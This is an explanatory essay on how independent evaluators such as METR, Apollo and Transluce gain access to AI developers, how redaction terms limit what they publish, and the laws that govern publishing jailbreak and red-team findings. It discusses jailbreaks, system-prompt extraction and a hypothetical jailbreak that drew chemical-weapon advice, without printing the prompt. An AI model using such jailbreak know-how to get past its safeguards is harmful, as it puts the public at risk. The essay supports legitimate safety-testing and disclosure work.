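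The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft one week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits for accuracy. But the report explains that any company could have withdrawn without public disclosure until it approved the use of its own non-public information. Readers therefore know that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth joined, disliked its private report and left.

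The companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admits was a subjective call. It also admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgment. It was slow to object to redactions, and it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR deserves some credit for disclosing these compromises, but readers still can't tell what it left out.

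On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access. Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish all the relevant information because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Instead, METR would see this information and publish "reasoned conclusions". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic has no veto over those conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) described as covering "certain sensitive findings". According to METR's account of its first big assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds like a broader power.

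OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they publish independently, but OpenAI can have confidential information removed and ask for delays. Apollo has six people inside the company for four months and plans two public reports. According to Apollo's summary of its terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Every evaluator should ask for this limit on redactions in its own agreement.

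Apollo also accepted an unusual rule that it can't publish anything based on what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from an employee's careless or mistaken remark, but it also lets the company refuse to confirm something true and embarrassing. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

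Transluce takes no payment for its six-week pilot with OpenAI. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it has editorial control, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction seems more serious to me, since dangerous behavior may turn up in a model months before the public can use it.

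The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives Transluce's full findings, including the parts Transluce can't publish, and hears disputes over redactions.

Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers and will publish some of what it learns. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and sets its own priorities there.

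| Agreement | Can the developer stop publication? | What can it remove? | What can the evaluator say about removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR with four developers, May 2026 | No, but a company could leave silently | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted only those it judged highly relevant |
| METR's review for Anthropic, October 2026 | Yes | Any part | METR reported that Anthropic removed nothing |
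| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | No | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo with OpenAI, November 2026 | No | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | How removals affect its conclusions |
| Transluce with OpenAI, November 2026 | Only results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

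Good publication terms are of little use if the evaluator never sees the evidence. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported complaints that the program fell far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

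The argument sharpened within three weeks, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was limiting the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Nightingale researchers thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). Whoever is right, the public heard about the dispute while there was still time to resolve it, and Apollo had negotiated the right to discuss its working conditions. An evaluator should define the assessment's scope in the contract as carefully as the redaction terms.

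### The assessment with most of its evidence missing

On November 5, 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the uncertainty was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

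METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

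Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help any competitor, and people who fear a race between developers have reason not to want it published either. But the same reason would justify withholding almost any evidence on this subject, and withholding it also protects Anthropic's commercial lead. Outsiders can't check how much of the missing evidence needed to be withheld.

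Readers also can't form their own view of the redacted evidence. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together, so another expert might reach a different conclusion. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had made the general argument six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that the field has no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and that it can't develop safety standards while it has to rely on opaque judgment.

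Still, METR's access gave the public information it would otherwise have missed. Anthropic's public risk report in August had described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

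The contract let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. An evaluator could also ask for the right to judge the redactions, which would give readers a second opinion on whether they were justified. METR (2026) did this in March 2026 for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted report and assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons.

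### Can METR be independent of Anthropic?

Some critics think better contract clauses can't fix the relationship between evaluators and AI companies. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, who can't audit people they have dated or lived with, METR would probably have to step aside. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and he objects that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. By contrast, the law backs bank examiners, to whom Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators.

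METR answers the financial part of the charge fairly well. It is funded by donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it does use a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. It also has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove.

Money was probably never the main problem, though. METR needs access to do its work, and the companies decide whether to grant it. As a reader commented under METR's May report: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The November reports are evidence against the harshest version of the criticism, because an evaluator controlled by Anthropic would be unlikely to suggest that the company's public figure was misleading. But METR could produce those reports only because Anthropic had agreed to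 give it access, and nothing in the arrangement obliges Anthropic to do so next year.

### Terms that forbid publishing test results

Ordinary customers sometimes face publication bans too. In the early 1980s the computer scientist David DeWitt published benchmark results that made Oracle's database look slow. Oracle responded by forbidding its customers to publish benchmarks without permission, and other software companies adopted similar terms, which are still called DeWitt clauses.

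The best-known court challenge to a ban on publishing test results is *People v. Network Associates* (2003). Network Associates sold McAfee antivirus software with a notice that customers could not publish reviews or disclose benchmark results without its consent. It had invoked the ban against a magazine that reviewed one of its products unfavorably. New York's attorney general sued, and a state trial court ordered the company to stop using the notice. The judge objected that the wording could deceive customers, partly because it called the ban one of the "rules and regulations", which suggested that some authority other than the company had imposed it. The court didn't hold that every such ban is void.

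Congress went further with the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016. It voids any term in a standard, non-negotiable sales contract that stops an individual customer from publishing a review, a "performance assessment" or a similar analysis of a product. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce the Act, and a customer can cite it if a company sues. A chatbot's terms of service look like such a contract, and the hypothetical researcher's count of 34 successes in 50 tries looks like a performance assessment. No court appears to have applied the Act to an AI test.

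It would leave her with several problems all the same:

- The Act protects what she publishes about the product, but not how she tested it, so a developer could still enforce a ban on jailbreaking.
- It has exceptions for trade secrets, confidential commercial information and potentially damaging computer code. A developer might argue that a working jailbreak is close enough to damaging code.
- It protects individuals. If her university had bought the account, she might not be a party to the contract.
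- It doesn't cover employment contracts or negotiated agreements like METR's. It probably doesn't cover bug bounty rules either, because a company running a bounty program isn't selling the tester anything.

The last gap matters most in practice. A researcher who submits a jailbreak through a bounty program that forbids disclosure may give up a right to publish that she would have had as a paying customer.

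### What counts as a trade secret

Trade secret law can apply to people who never signed an agreement. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. A developer's training methods usually qualify, and its unpublished safety results might too. A jailbreak that an outsider discovers probably doesn't qualify, because a developer can hardly have taken measures to keep secret a weakness it didn't know about.

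Trade secret law prohibits acquiring secrets by "improper means", such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation or breach of a duty to keep them secret. It expressly allows reverse engineering, which means using a lawfully obtained product's behavior to work out how it functions. A tester who infers a safety filter's rules by sending it thousands of harmless prompts is doing roughly the same thing. Terms of service often forbid reverse engineering, so the tester could still face a contract claim, and a developer would argue that breaking the ban made the tester's methods improper. Extracting a hidden system prompt is riskier. OpenEvidence accused its competitors of stealing secrets this way, but the suits ended before any court decided whether prompting a model to reveal secrets counts as improper means.

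Publishing leaked results can violate trade secret law if they are a trade secret and the publisher knows that an employee disclosed them in breach of a duty. US judges are still reluctant to block publication in advance. In 1999 a federal judge refused to stop a student who ran a website about Ford cars from posting the company's internal documents, even though Ford had shown that he was probably violating trade secret law. He could still have owed damages.

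Federal law also gives people immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity extends to secrets included in court filings made under seal. It applies to employees, contractors and outside testers, and a nondisclosure agreement can't remove it. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or reports of dangers that involve no suspected violation of law, and many AI safety findings concern dangers of that kind.

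EU law is more permissive on both points. Its trade secrets directive protects disclosures made in exercising freedom of expression, and disclosures that reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" if they are made to protect the public interest. But it allows reverse engineering only if no valid contract forbids it.

### Employees who want to speak

Employees have stronger legal protection than evaluators, but it covers fewer disclosures than many of them may think. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain employees for reporting a danger, or to have a policy or contract that prevents such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.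 The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It probably doesn't cover an embedded evaluator, who works for someone else, and a salesperson who finds a bad test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not posting the finding online. Large developers must also offer a way to report anonymously inside the company.

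If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A separate federal rule forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026), had accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The researchers could have been right about safety and still have broken a valid policy. Under SB 53 their protection would depend largely on what they disclosed and to whom. OpenAI couldn't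 lawfully apply its policy to a qualifying report to the attorney general, but it would have much more freedom to enforce the policy if the researchers had given the same information to a friend at another company.

The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026, also protects workers who go public if official channels failed to act, or if they reasonably believe the violation poses an imminent danger to the public. It covers people who work for a company's contractors, so it could help an embedded evaluator. But like the American immunity for trade secrets, it requires a suspected violation of the law.

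### Unpublished results and the stock market

Some developers, including Google's parent company and Meta, are publicly traded. An evaluator who learns that such a company's next model has a serious flaw might be able to profit by selling the company's shares before the report comes out. Such a trade is insider trading even though the evaluator isn't an insider. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court held that people commit securities fraud if they trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. The SEC's rules say that agreeing to keep information confidential creates such a duty, so an evaluator who signs a nondisclosure agreement has one.

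The information must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A finding that could delay a major product is probably material, but a slightly worse bias score probably isn't. Tipping off a friend can also be illegal. Trading in a different company's shares, such as those of a private developer's largest listed partner, isn't safe either. In 2024 a jury found a drug company executive liable for buying options in a competitor after he learned confidentially that his employer was about to be sold.

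The simplest policy is for evaluators not to own or trade shares in the companies they test or in those companies' close partners. Anthropic's criteria for independent evaluators rule out owning equity in the company being evaluated. Evaluators need to be just as careful on prediction markets. METR warns its staff that forecasting on topics they have inside knowledge of can easily leak that knowledge, and betting real money could also violate federal rules against fraud in derivatives markets.

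The hypothetical researcher is in a different position, because she found her jailbreak through an ordinary account and never promised any developer that she would keep it confidential. Investors often trade on their own research. In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in St. Jude Medical's heart devices and shared them with an investment firm, which bet against St. Jude's shares before publishing. St. Jude sued both companies for defamation. Even if the researcher's trade were legal, it would give a developer's lawyers a strong reason to doubt her good faith, which both the Justice Department's policy and most safe harbors require.

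## Removing material that is unlawful to publish

A tester who has broken no law and hasn't signed away the right to publish may still have material that she can't lawfully include in a report. It is usually a small part of the finding, such as a few paragraphs of a model's answer, and the report loses little without it. Leaving out images of child sexual abuse may not be enough, because generating or keeping them can be a crime even if nobody else sees them.

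A good motive helps much more with some kinds of material than with others.

| Material | Does the publisher's intent matter? | Does a research purpose help? |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse images (US) | She must know what the images are, but needs no bad purpose | No |
| Child sexual abuse images (UK) | Much the same | Sometimes for possessing them, rarely for generating them |
| Weapons instructions (US) | Yes, she must intend or know of a planned violent crime | There is no exception, but she rarely needs one |
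| Information useful to terrorists (UK) | The prosecution needn't prove a terrorist purpose | Yes, if it is academic research or journalism |
| Nuclear weapons data (US) | For a criminal charge, yes | No |
| Export-controlled technology (US) | For a criminal charge, yes; for a civil fine, no | Yes, for much published or fundamental research |
| Personal data (EU) | An innocent mistake can still break the rules | Partly |
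| Copyrighted text (US) | No | Often, as fair use |

### Child sexual abuse images

The main federal statute on child sexual abuse images, section 2252A in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, makes it a crime to knowingly possess one. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison, or 20 if the child is under 12. Knowingly sending or receiving an image carries a minimum of five years. The section has no exception for research, but it offers a defense to people who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. Some image generators return four pictures per prompt, so a single successful test could put a tester over the limit. The defense covers only possession, not receiving. Because the statute also punishes attempts and solicitation, a prompt could expose a tester to prosecution even if the model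 refuses it.

The law is less clear if no real child was involved. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on purely virtual images. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that Congress then passed section 1466A, which expressly covers computer-generated images but only if they are legally obscene. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, concluded that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated abuse images but not others, such as faked pornography of real teenage girls. She expected platforms to report all such images regardless, so police could contact a tester long before a court considered whether the images were protected.

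In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge that Steven Anderegg had possessed obscene AI-generated images, because the Constitution protects private possession of obscene material at home. The government appealed. Testers can't rely much on the ruling, because a university laboratory isn't a home and they can't know in advance whether the model will produce a recognizable child.

These rules also make it harder to find out which models are dangerous. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that no federal law protects companies or researchers who test whether models can generate this material. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its ban, but that doesn't protect testers from federal prosecution. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, told Mithani that the group would test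 more if it knew which parts were legally risky.

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a narrow safe harbor for this testing. The Justice Department could also make a revocable promise not to prosecute, like its policy on security research. To stop abusers from posing as testers, she suggested protecting only a company's own staff and contractors. That seems sensible, but it would leave out academics and journalists who test without a developer's permission. She repeated her call for a safe harbor after the scandal over Grok's images, Newser reported. Congress doesn't appear to have passed one. The *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025), which reached the House in May 2026, would protect companies that store abuse images for the police, not people who test AI models.

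Testers can still learn a lot without asking a model for anything illegal. Thorn assumes that a model that can draw both children and nude adults can combine the two. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, has been studying a harmless version of the same problem. After her team filtered out about 94% of the training images of a concept such as children, the model could still produce a child wearing glasses. This suggests that filtering the training data may not be enough to prevent such combinations.

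An illegal image can still turn up by accident. A tester who gets one should stop and not take a screenshot or send the image to the developer as evidence, because sending it could count as distribution. She should call a lawyer at once and report the image to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the only group the federal government authorizes to handle this material. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) describes a standard form companies can use for such reports. The form labels the image as coming from a test, so that the police don't search for an ordinary suspect or victim.

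In Britain it is illegal to make, possess or share such images, whether or not AI made them. A person who possesses one can argue that she had a legitimate reason, which may include research, though courts tend to be skeptical. That defense doesn't cover making an image, and generating one counts as making it. A separate defense covers work necessary to prevent or investigate crime, but an ordinary AI tester probably couldn't rely on it.

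Parliament has tried to fix this with the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets a minister authorize testers and give them a defense to listed offenses, including some involving extreme pornography and faked intimate images of adults. Ministers could authorize AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The power took effect on June 29, 2026, but nobody can use the defense until the government makes the necessary regulations, which it doesn't appear to have done yet.

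The same Act creates an offense of making, possessing or supplying a "thing" made or adapted for creating abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offense was not yet in force as of August. Since a "thing" includes "information in electronic form", a jailbreak written to get such images out of an ordinary model might qualify, which would make even keeping the prompt a crime. The government's factsheet on the Act (2026) describes the offense as aimed at offenders who optimize models for this purpose, so a court might well read the offense more narrowly, but I wouldn't rely on that.

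Germany also punishes generating, possessing and distributing this material, as *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) notes.

Fake intimate images of adults are easier to deal with, because testers can use photographs of adults who have agreed to take part. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images without consent. It exempts good-faith disclosures for legitimate scientific or educational purposes, but a report rarely needs to show the images.

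### Weapons instructions

Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone had posted a recipe for a similar bomb online. After years of argument about free speech, Congress responded with 18 U.S.C. 842(p). The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that the law covers teaching people to make or use explosives and weapons of mass destruction, including chemical and biological weapons, and distributing information on how to do so. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

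The law applies only if the publisher intends someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the person receiving it plans to. A publisher who releases a finding to warn people has neither that intent nor that knowledge. But if a stranger privately asked for the full transcripts and said he wanted to poison his coworkers, sending them could be a crime even if the publisher disapproved of his plan.

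British law is much stricter. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, or to view it online, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. The prosecution doesn't have to prove a terrorist purpose. A reasonable excuse is a defense, and since 2019 this has expressly included academic research and journalism. Once the defendant produces some evidence of an excuse, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

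A university researcher should therefore be reasonably safe, but someone testing models alone has to do more to justify her work. She should write down her research purpose before she starts and delete dangerous answers she no longer needs. She also has to be careful about what she publishes, because the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to distribute material that helps terrorists if the publisher is reckless about that effect.

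### Nuclear secrets and the *Progressive* case

The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, and on producing the material that fuels them, unless the government has declassified it. The information is secret from the moment it exists, even if the person who worked it out has never seen a classified document. Read literally, the Act would cover a bomb design that a chatbot put together from public physics papers, though no court has ruled on that.

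Under the Atomic Energy Act, disclosing Restricted Data is a crime if the person has reason to believe it will be used to harm the United States or help another country. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, or life if the person intends that result. The Act has no defense for research. It also lets the government ask a court to block publication in advance, as the government did in *United States v. Progressive* (1979).

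Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping ordinary Americans out of the debate about nuclear weapons. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish his article and sent material from it to the Department of Energy for an accuracy check. The government asked the magazine to leave out the technical details and sued when it refused.

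In March, Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from publishing the technical parts of the article. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help another country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He wrote that a mistake in the magazine's favor "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but Warren thought this case was different because those papers described the past and because the Atomic Energy Act specifically allowed injunctions.

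The injunction lasted about six months. During that time, the magazine's side learned that the government had left a report containing similar information on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who followed nuclear weapons as a hobby, described much of the same design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A Madison paper printed the letter on September 16, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* published the article in November.

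The appeals court never ruled, so nobody knows whether the injunction would have survived. But the case shows that a judge may well delay publication before resolving the legal questions if the feared harm is severe enough. The magazine also drew the government's attention by asking for a fact-check.

An AI tester who gets what looks like a working nuclear design from a model can't safely show it to an ordinary physicist to check whether it would work. It is best not to ask the model for one. Developers can work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, whose experts have the necessary clearances, to test whether a model can produce such a design. A tester who already has one should keep it off email and shared drives and ask a lawyer how to approach the government.

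### Export controls

American export rules restrict sending some technical information abroad or disclosing it to foreigners inside the United States. The Commerce Department's rules mainly cover technology with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department's cover weapons, including some chemical agents. A willful violation can be punished by up to 20 years in prison, and an honest mistake can lead to a civil fine.

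Both sets of rules exclude information that is already public, along with much basic university research. Under the Commerce rules, posting unclassified technical information on an open website counts as publishing it, and so does submitting a paper to a journal. As a result, a tester might be free to post a technical detail publicly but need a license to email it privately to a grader in another country.

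The State Department's exclusion is narrower. The department has argued that people can't avoid its rules by posting restricted information online, and in 2013 it told the company Defense Distributed to take down its files for 3D-printed guns. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that posting production details for a nerve agent makes them lawful to share.

European law also exempts basic scientific research, but authorities may read the exemption narrowly. In 2013 a Dutch court held that the virologist Ron Fouchier had needed an export license to publish his research on how bird flu could spread between ferrets. An appeals court later threw out the ruling on procedural grounds, which left the question open.

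### How far the First Amendment protects technical speech

The best-known free speech challenge to export controls came from Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government classed encryption as a munition and told him he needed a license. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules gave officials too much power to block it. The decision isn't binding, because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. A lawyer can still cite its reasoning, and a federal appeals court in Ohio agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

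A warning about an AI model is easier to defend than a working encryption program because its main purpose is to inform people about a danger. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction and held that the state can punish people for advocating crime only if they intend to cause imminent lawbreaking and are likely to succeed. An AI safety report almost never comes close to meeting that standard.

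The First Amendment protects detailed instructions less than advocacy. In 1993 James Perry murdered three people in Maryland, closely following the advice in *Hit Man*, a book published by Paladin Press, and the victims' families sued the publisher. Paladin wanted an early ruling that the First Amendment protected it whatever its motives, so it conceded for the sake of argument that it had intended to help criminals. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let the suit go ahead, and Paladin later settled. The judges stressed how unusual the concession was and said it would almost never be reasonable to infer a criminal purpose from an ordinary book, film or news report.

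These cases suggest that an American tester is very unlikely to lose in court over a report that describes a dangerous output and explains why it matters. Her defense would be much weaker if she printed a complete recipe, even under the heading "Warning". A court would look at what she published and why, and readers don't need the temperatures and quantities to understand the risk.

### Other people's data and writing

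Models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data, and a tester who publishes the full transcript republishes those details. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that OpenAI's GPT-2 could be made to output a real person's name, email address, phone number and postal address. They blacked out these details in their paper without making it less convincing.

In the EU, a publisher needs a legal basis for releasing someone's personal data, and the value of the research doesn't automatically provide one. The General Data Protection Regulation requires member states to provide exemptions for journalism and academic work, but these vary between countries, and it is hard to argue that a paper on memorization needs to include real phone numbers. American law is less strict. The First Amendment generally protects the publication of true, lawfully obtained information about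 matters of public concern, but a private person might still sue over something like a medical diagnosis. If the model made up the diagnosis, publishing it with a real person's name could be libel.

Copyrighted text can be harder to leave out, because the finding may be that the model reproduced it. Copying can infringe copyright even when it is well meant. In the United States, a tester who quotes part of a song or article to show that a model memorized it has a strong claim to fair use, which favors criticism and research. The claim weakens as she prints more, especially if people could read her appendix instead of buying the original. She can usually print a short matching passage and give the total number of matching words. UK and EU law also allow quotation for purposes such as criticism, within limits.

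### Proving a dangerous output without printing it

A report isn't much use if the tester only writes that the model produced something terrible. Readers want to know how often it happened, how bad it was and why they should believe her. She can explain all of this without publishing the dangerous part.

Scores show how often the model produced harmful output, provided that they include the number of attempts. The Technology Coalition points out that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts mean something very different from 500 in 10 million. The report should also explain how the tester chose the prompts and what counted as a success. If the tester kept rewording a request until it worked, the success rate of the final wording doesn't show how easily an ordinary user would find that wording.

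Chatbots often produce nonsense that sounds convincing, so scores alone can't show that an answer was dangerous, and she needs an expert to judge that. A chemist who had no part in the testing can grade the answers against criteria written in advance and judge whether they go beyond what a web search would turn up. A second expert makes the result more credible, particularly if she reports where the two disagreed. Readers have to trust the graders, so she should name them in the report if they consent, or at least describe their qualifications.

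Excerpts help show that the model cooperated. The tester can print the sentence in which the model agrees to help, then replace the substances, quantities, conditions and order of steps with a note such as "[four steps removed]". She should delete the text rather than draw a black box over it, because readers can often copy the words under a box in a PDF. She should also check file names, screenshots and the data behind any charts for the same details.

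Finally, a trusted body can keep the originals so that someone other than the tester can check them. For a chemical or biological finding, this might be a government AI institute or a laboratory that already handles sensitive material, if it agrees to take them. The tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the file, which is a short string of characters calculated from its contents. Anyone who later gets access to the original can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has altered the file. None of this works for child abuse images, because even a well-meaning university can't legally store them for the tester.

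### What the invented researcher should remove

The hypothetical researcher has dangerous chemical advice from three models. Her purpose is to warn people, so American law on weapons instructions shouldn't stop her from writing about the advice. But she doesn't know enough chemistry to tell how close the answers come to a working recipe, and the export rules may cover some of the details. She should not publish the full answers, and she should find a qualified grader in her own country, ideally through a government institute. If the grader is abroad, or is a foreign citizen working in the United States, the researcher should ask an export lawyer before sending anything.

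A researcher in London also has to consider the test answers already on her laptop, because possessing them may be an offence under the Terrorism Act. An academic post would help her show a reasonable excuse, and so would notes written before the tests that explain what she was studying. She should encrypt the answers, keep them out of shared cloud folders, and delete them once a trusted body has a copy.

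She can report that the pattern worked on the first model in 34 of 50 tries, and give the equivalent figures for the other two. She can add, for example, that a chemist judged 20 of those 34 answers accurate enough to worry about. She can quote the opening sentence of one model's answer and remove the rest. Before publishing, she should search the excerpts for real names and long passages that the model may have copied from a textbook.

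She has a harder decision to make about publishing the prompt pattern. The pattern contains no chemistry, and none of these laws clearly forbids an American from publishing it as a warning. But it would let any reader get the missing steps from the models.

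## Deciding how much detail to release

Security experts have argued since the nineteenth century about whether to publish information like the hypothetical researcher's prompt pattern. Some dismiss secrecy as "security by obscurity", which means relying on attackers not knowing about a system or its flaws. Others think that publishing a flaw mostly helps criminals. The answer depends on who already knows about the flaw, who could fix it and how quickly.

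### The case for publishing everything

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key, which the army can easily change, should need to be secret. Critics of security by obscurity usually trace their argument to this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle.

Kerckhoffs's principle is narrower than people who cite it sometimes suggest. Under the principle, designers shouldn't depend on secrecy, but they don't have to publish their designs, and a secret design may still slow attackers down. The principle also doesn't cover what to do about a system that is already in use and fails this test, as chatbots often do. A jailbreak works because the safeguard fails once someone knows the right wording. Kerckhoffs would presumably have told the developer to build a better safeguard, but that doesn't settle whether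 the researcher should publish the wording in the meantime.

In the 1990s many software researchers posted full details of flaws on public mailing lists, often with working attack code. They argued that companies ignored private reports, that customers can't defend themselves against a flaw they haven't heard of, and that serious criminals probably know about it already. In 2001 Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response center, called this "information anarchy" and said it had helped the people behind destructive worms such as Code Red. He still wanted researchers to warn people about flaws, but without publishing the attack code.

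Even supporters of disclosure don't recommend disclosing everything, as Byrden (2004) pointed out on a mailing list, so much of the dispute is about how much detail a warning needs.

### Swire's model of who benefits

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) tried to explain why computer experts say "there is no security through obscurity" while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships." He asked how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, and sorted the answers into four cases.

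| | Helps defenders a little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a little** | Public domain: publishing makes little difference | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell the defenders and try to keep it from attackers |

Swire thought that computer security often favors openness because attackers can keep trying. A hidden booby trap may surprise the first soldiers who attack a base, but hackers can easily test a firewall or a popular program repeatedly and learn from each failure, so they eventually discover its secrets. Publishing also does more good when the defenders are scattered, because nobody can warn them all privately or order them to install a fix.

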